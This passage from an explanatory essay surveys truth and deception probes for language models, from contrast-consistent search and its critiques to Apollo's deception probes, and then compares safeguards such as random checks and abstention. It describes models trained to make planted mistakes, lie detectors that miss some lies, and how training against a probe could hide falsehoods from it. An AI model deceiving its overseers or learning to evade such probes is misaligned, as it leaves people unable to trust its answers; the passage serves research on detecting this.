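A truth probe is a simple formula that estimates from a network's internal state whether a statement is true. Because it doesn't use the network's answers, it could provide the kind of feedback that the impossibility theorem does not rule out.

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues trained probes without telling them which statements were true. They turned each question into a pair of statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two statements, training minimises the average of

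(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is zero if the probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero if at least one probability is 0, which stops the probe from answering 50% to everything. Across six language models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. The probes also remained accurate when misleading prompts made the models answer badly.

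Truth satisfies these conditions, but so does any other yes-or-no property of the questions, as Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023. Both terms of the loss are zero for every question if the probe gives 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. In one experiment, the researchers randomly added one of two irrelevant words to each prompt, and the probes often learned to detect which word it was. When the prompt mentioned the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes tended to pick up her opinion instead of the correct answer.

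An evaluator's opinion is also a yes-or-no property, so a probe trained this way could learn to detect that opinion instead of the truth. The loss has many perfect solutions, so selecting the right one requires something besides the loss.

Labels can help with the selection. In 2024, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes on prompts without the name, which the models answered correctly. On prompts with "Bob", the best method recovered 89% of the gap between the models' truthful and untruthful performance. When those prompts also contained harder questions than the probe's training data, it recovered 75%. This is direct evidence that probes can generalise from easy questions to harder ones, although the researchers had trained the models to make these mistakes.

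More recent results are mixed. In early 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes to detect deception by a 70-billion-parameter language model. When set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in the tests. The researchers still considered this too weak to be a robust defence. Later that year, Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues tested several lie detectors on a wider range of lies and found that they consistently missed some kinds, especially when the transcript alone didn't reveal the lie.

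In December 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues reported a more flexible method. They trained a language model to take another model's internal state as input and answer questions about it in plain English. It could recover information that the researchers had trained into the other model but left out of the prompt.

In all these experiments, the researchers could check the results because they knew the right answers or had planted the secret. ELK is hardest when nobody outside the system knows the answer. Using a probe for feedback is also risky, because training might change how the network represents a falsehood so that the probe misses it, without making the answers honest. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues still listed feedback from such methods as future research.

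### Comparing the safeguards

Developers can use several safeguards that don't depend on understanding a network's internal state. Each works differently for the three bloggers:

| Safeguard | Result for the bloggers | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | 20 random checks have a 99% chance of finding a mistake | The developers can check only easy claims |
| Intervention | All three blogs repeat an error planted in the original | The planted error is unlike natural ones |
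| Rival models | Models with copying fit equally well and allow any accuracy | Every model shares the same false assumption |
| Abstention | A system that assumes infallible bloggers never abstains | The system is confident and wrong |

Direct measurement is the most useful of these methods here because it shows that the author makes mistakes and how often. An intervention would need only a few planted errors to reveal the copying, but it wouldn't show how accurate the author usually is. An intervention may be the better choice when the question is about cause and effect, as with the hospital's drug.

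The Scientist AI would not plan or run such experiments for its own purposes. Fornasiere and colleagues leave out any drive to resolve uncertainty by acting on the world, because an AI with that drive might act harmfully. People could still run the experiments, and Bengio and colleagues allow new observations to be added to the dataset for a later round of training. People would then be responsible for choosing which questions to investigate.

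Developers can compare rival models without collecting new data. If two models fit the labels equally well, but one gives a claim a probability of 100% and the other gives it 80%, the developers know that they can't use the labels to tell which model is right. Agreement between models is less informative, because they may all assume that the bloggers are independent.

Abstention depends on the other safeguards. Suppose a system answers only if it is at least 95% sure. If it treats the bloggers as infallible, it will answer every question and get a fifth of them wrong. Once it has learned from measurements that the bloggers are right 80% of the time, it will answer none. That may be the right policy for questions about dangerous chemicals, but it would make the system useless to someone who would accept an answer that is 80% likely to be correct.

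With a limited budget, the developers may do best to investigate a small random sample of the hard claims, even if each investigation is expensive. In the version where they had checked only the easy third, 50 random checks among the rest would put the author's accuracy there at about 70%, give or take 13 points. They could also include forecasts, which can be checked once the outcomes are known. Other claims, such as what someone was thinking on a particular day, may never be directly checkable. For those, the system could report how its answer changes under several plausible assumptions, or decline to answer.
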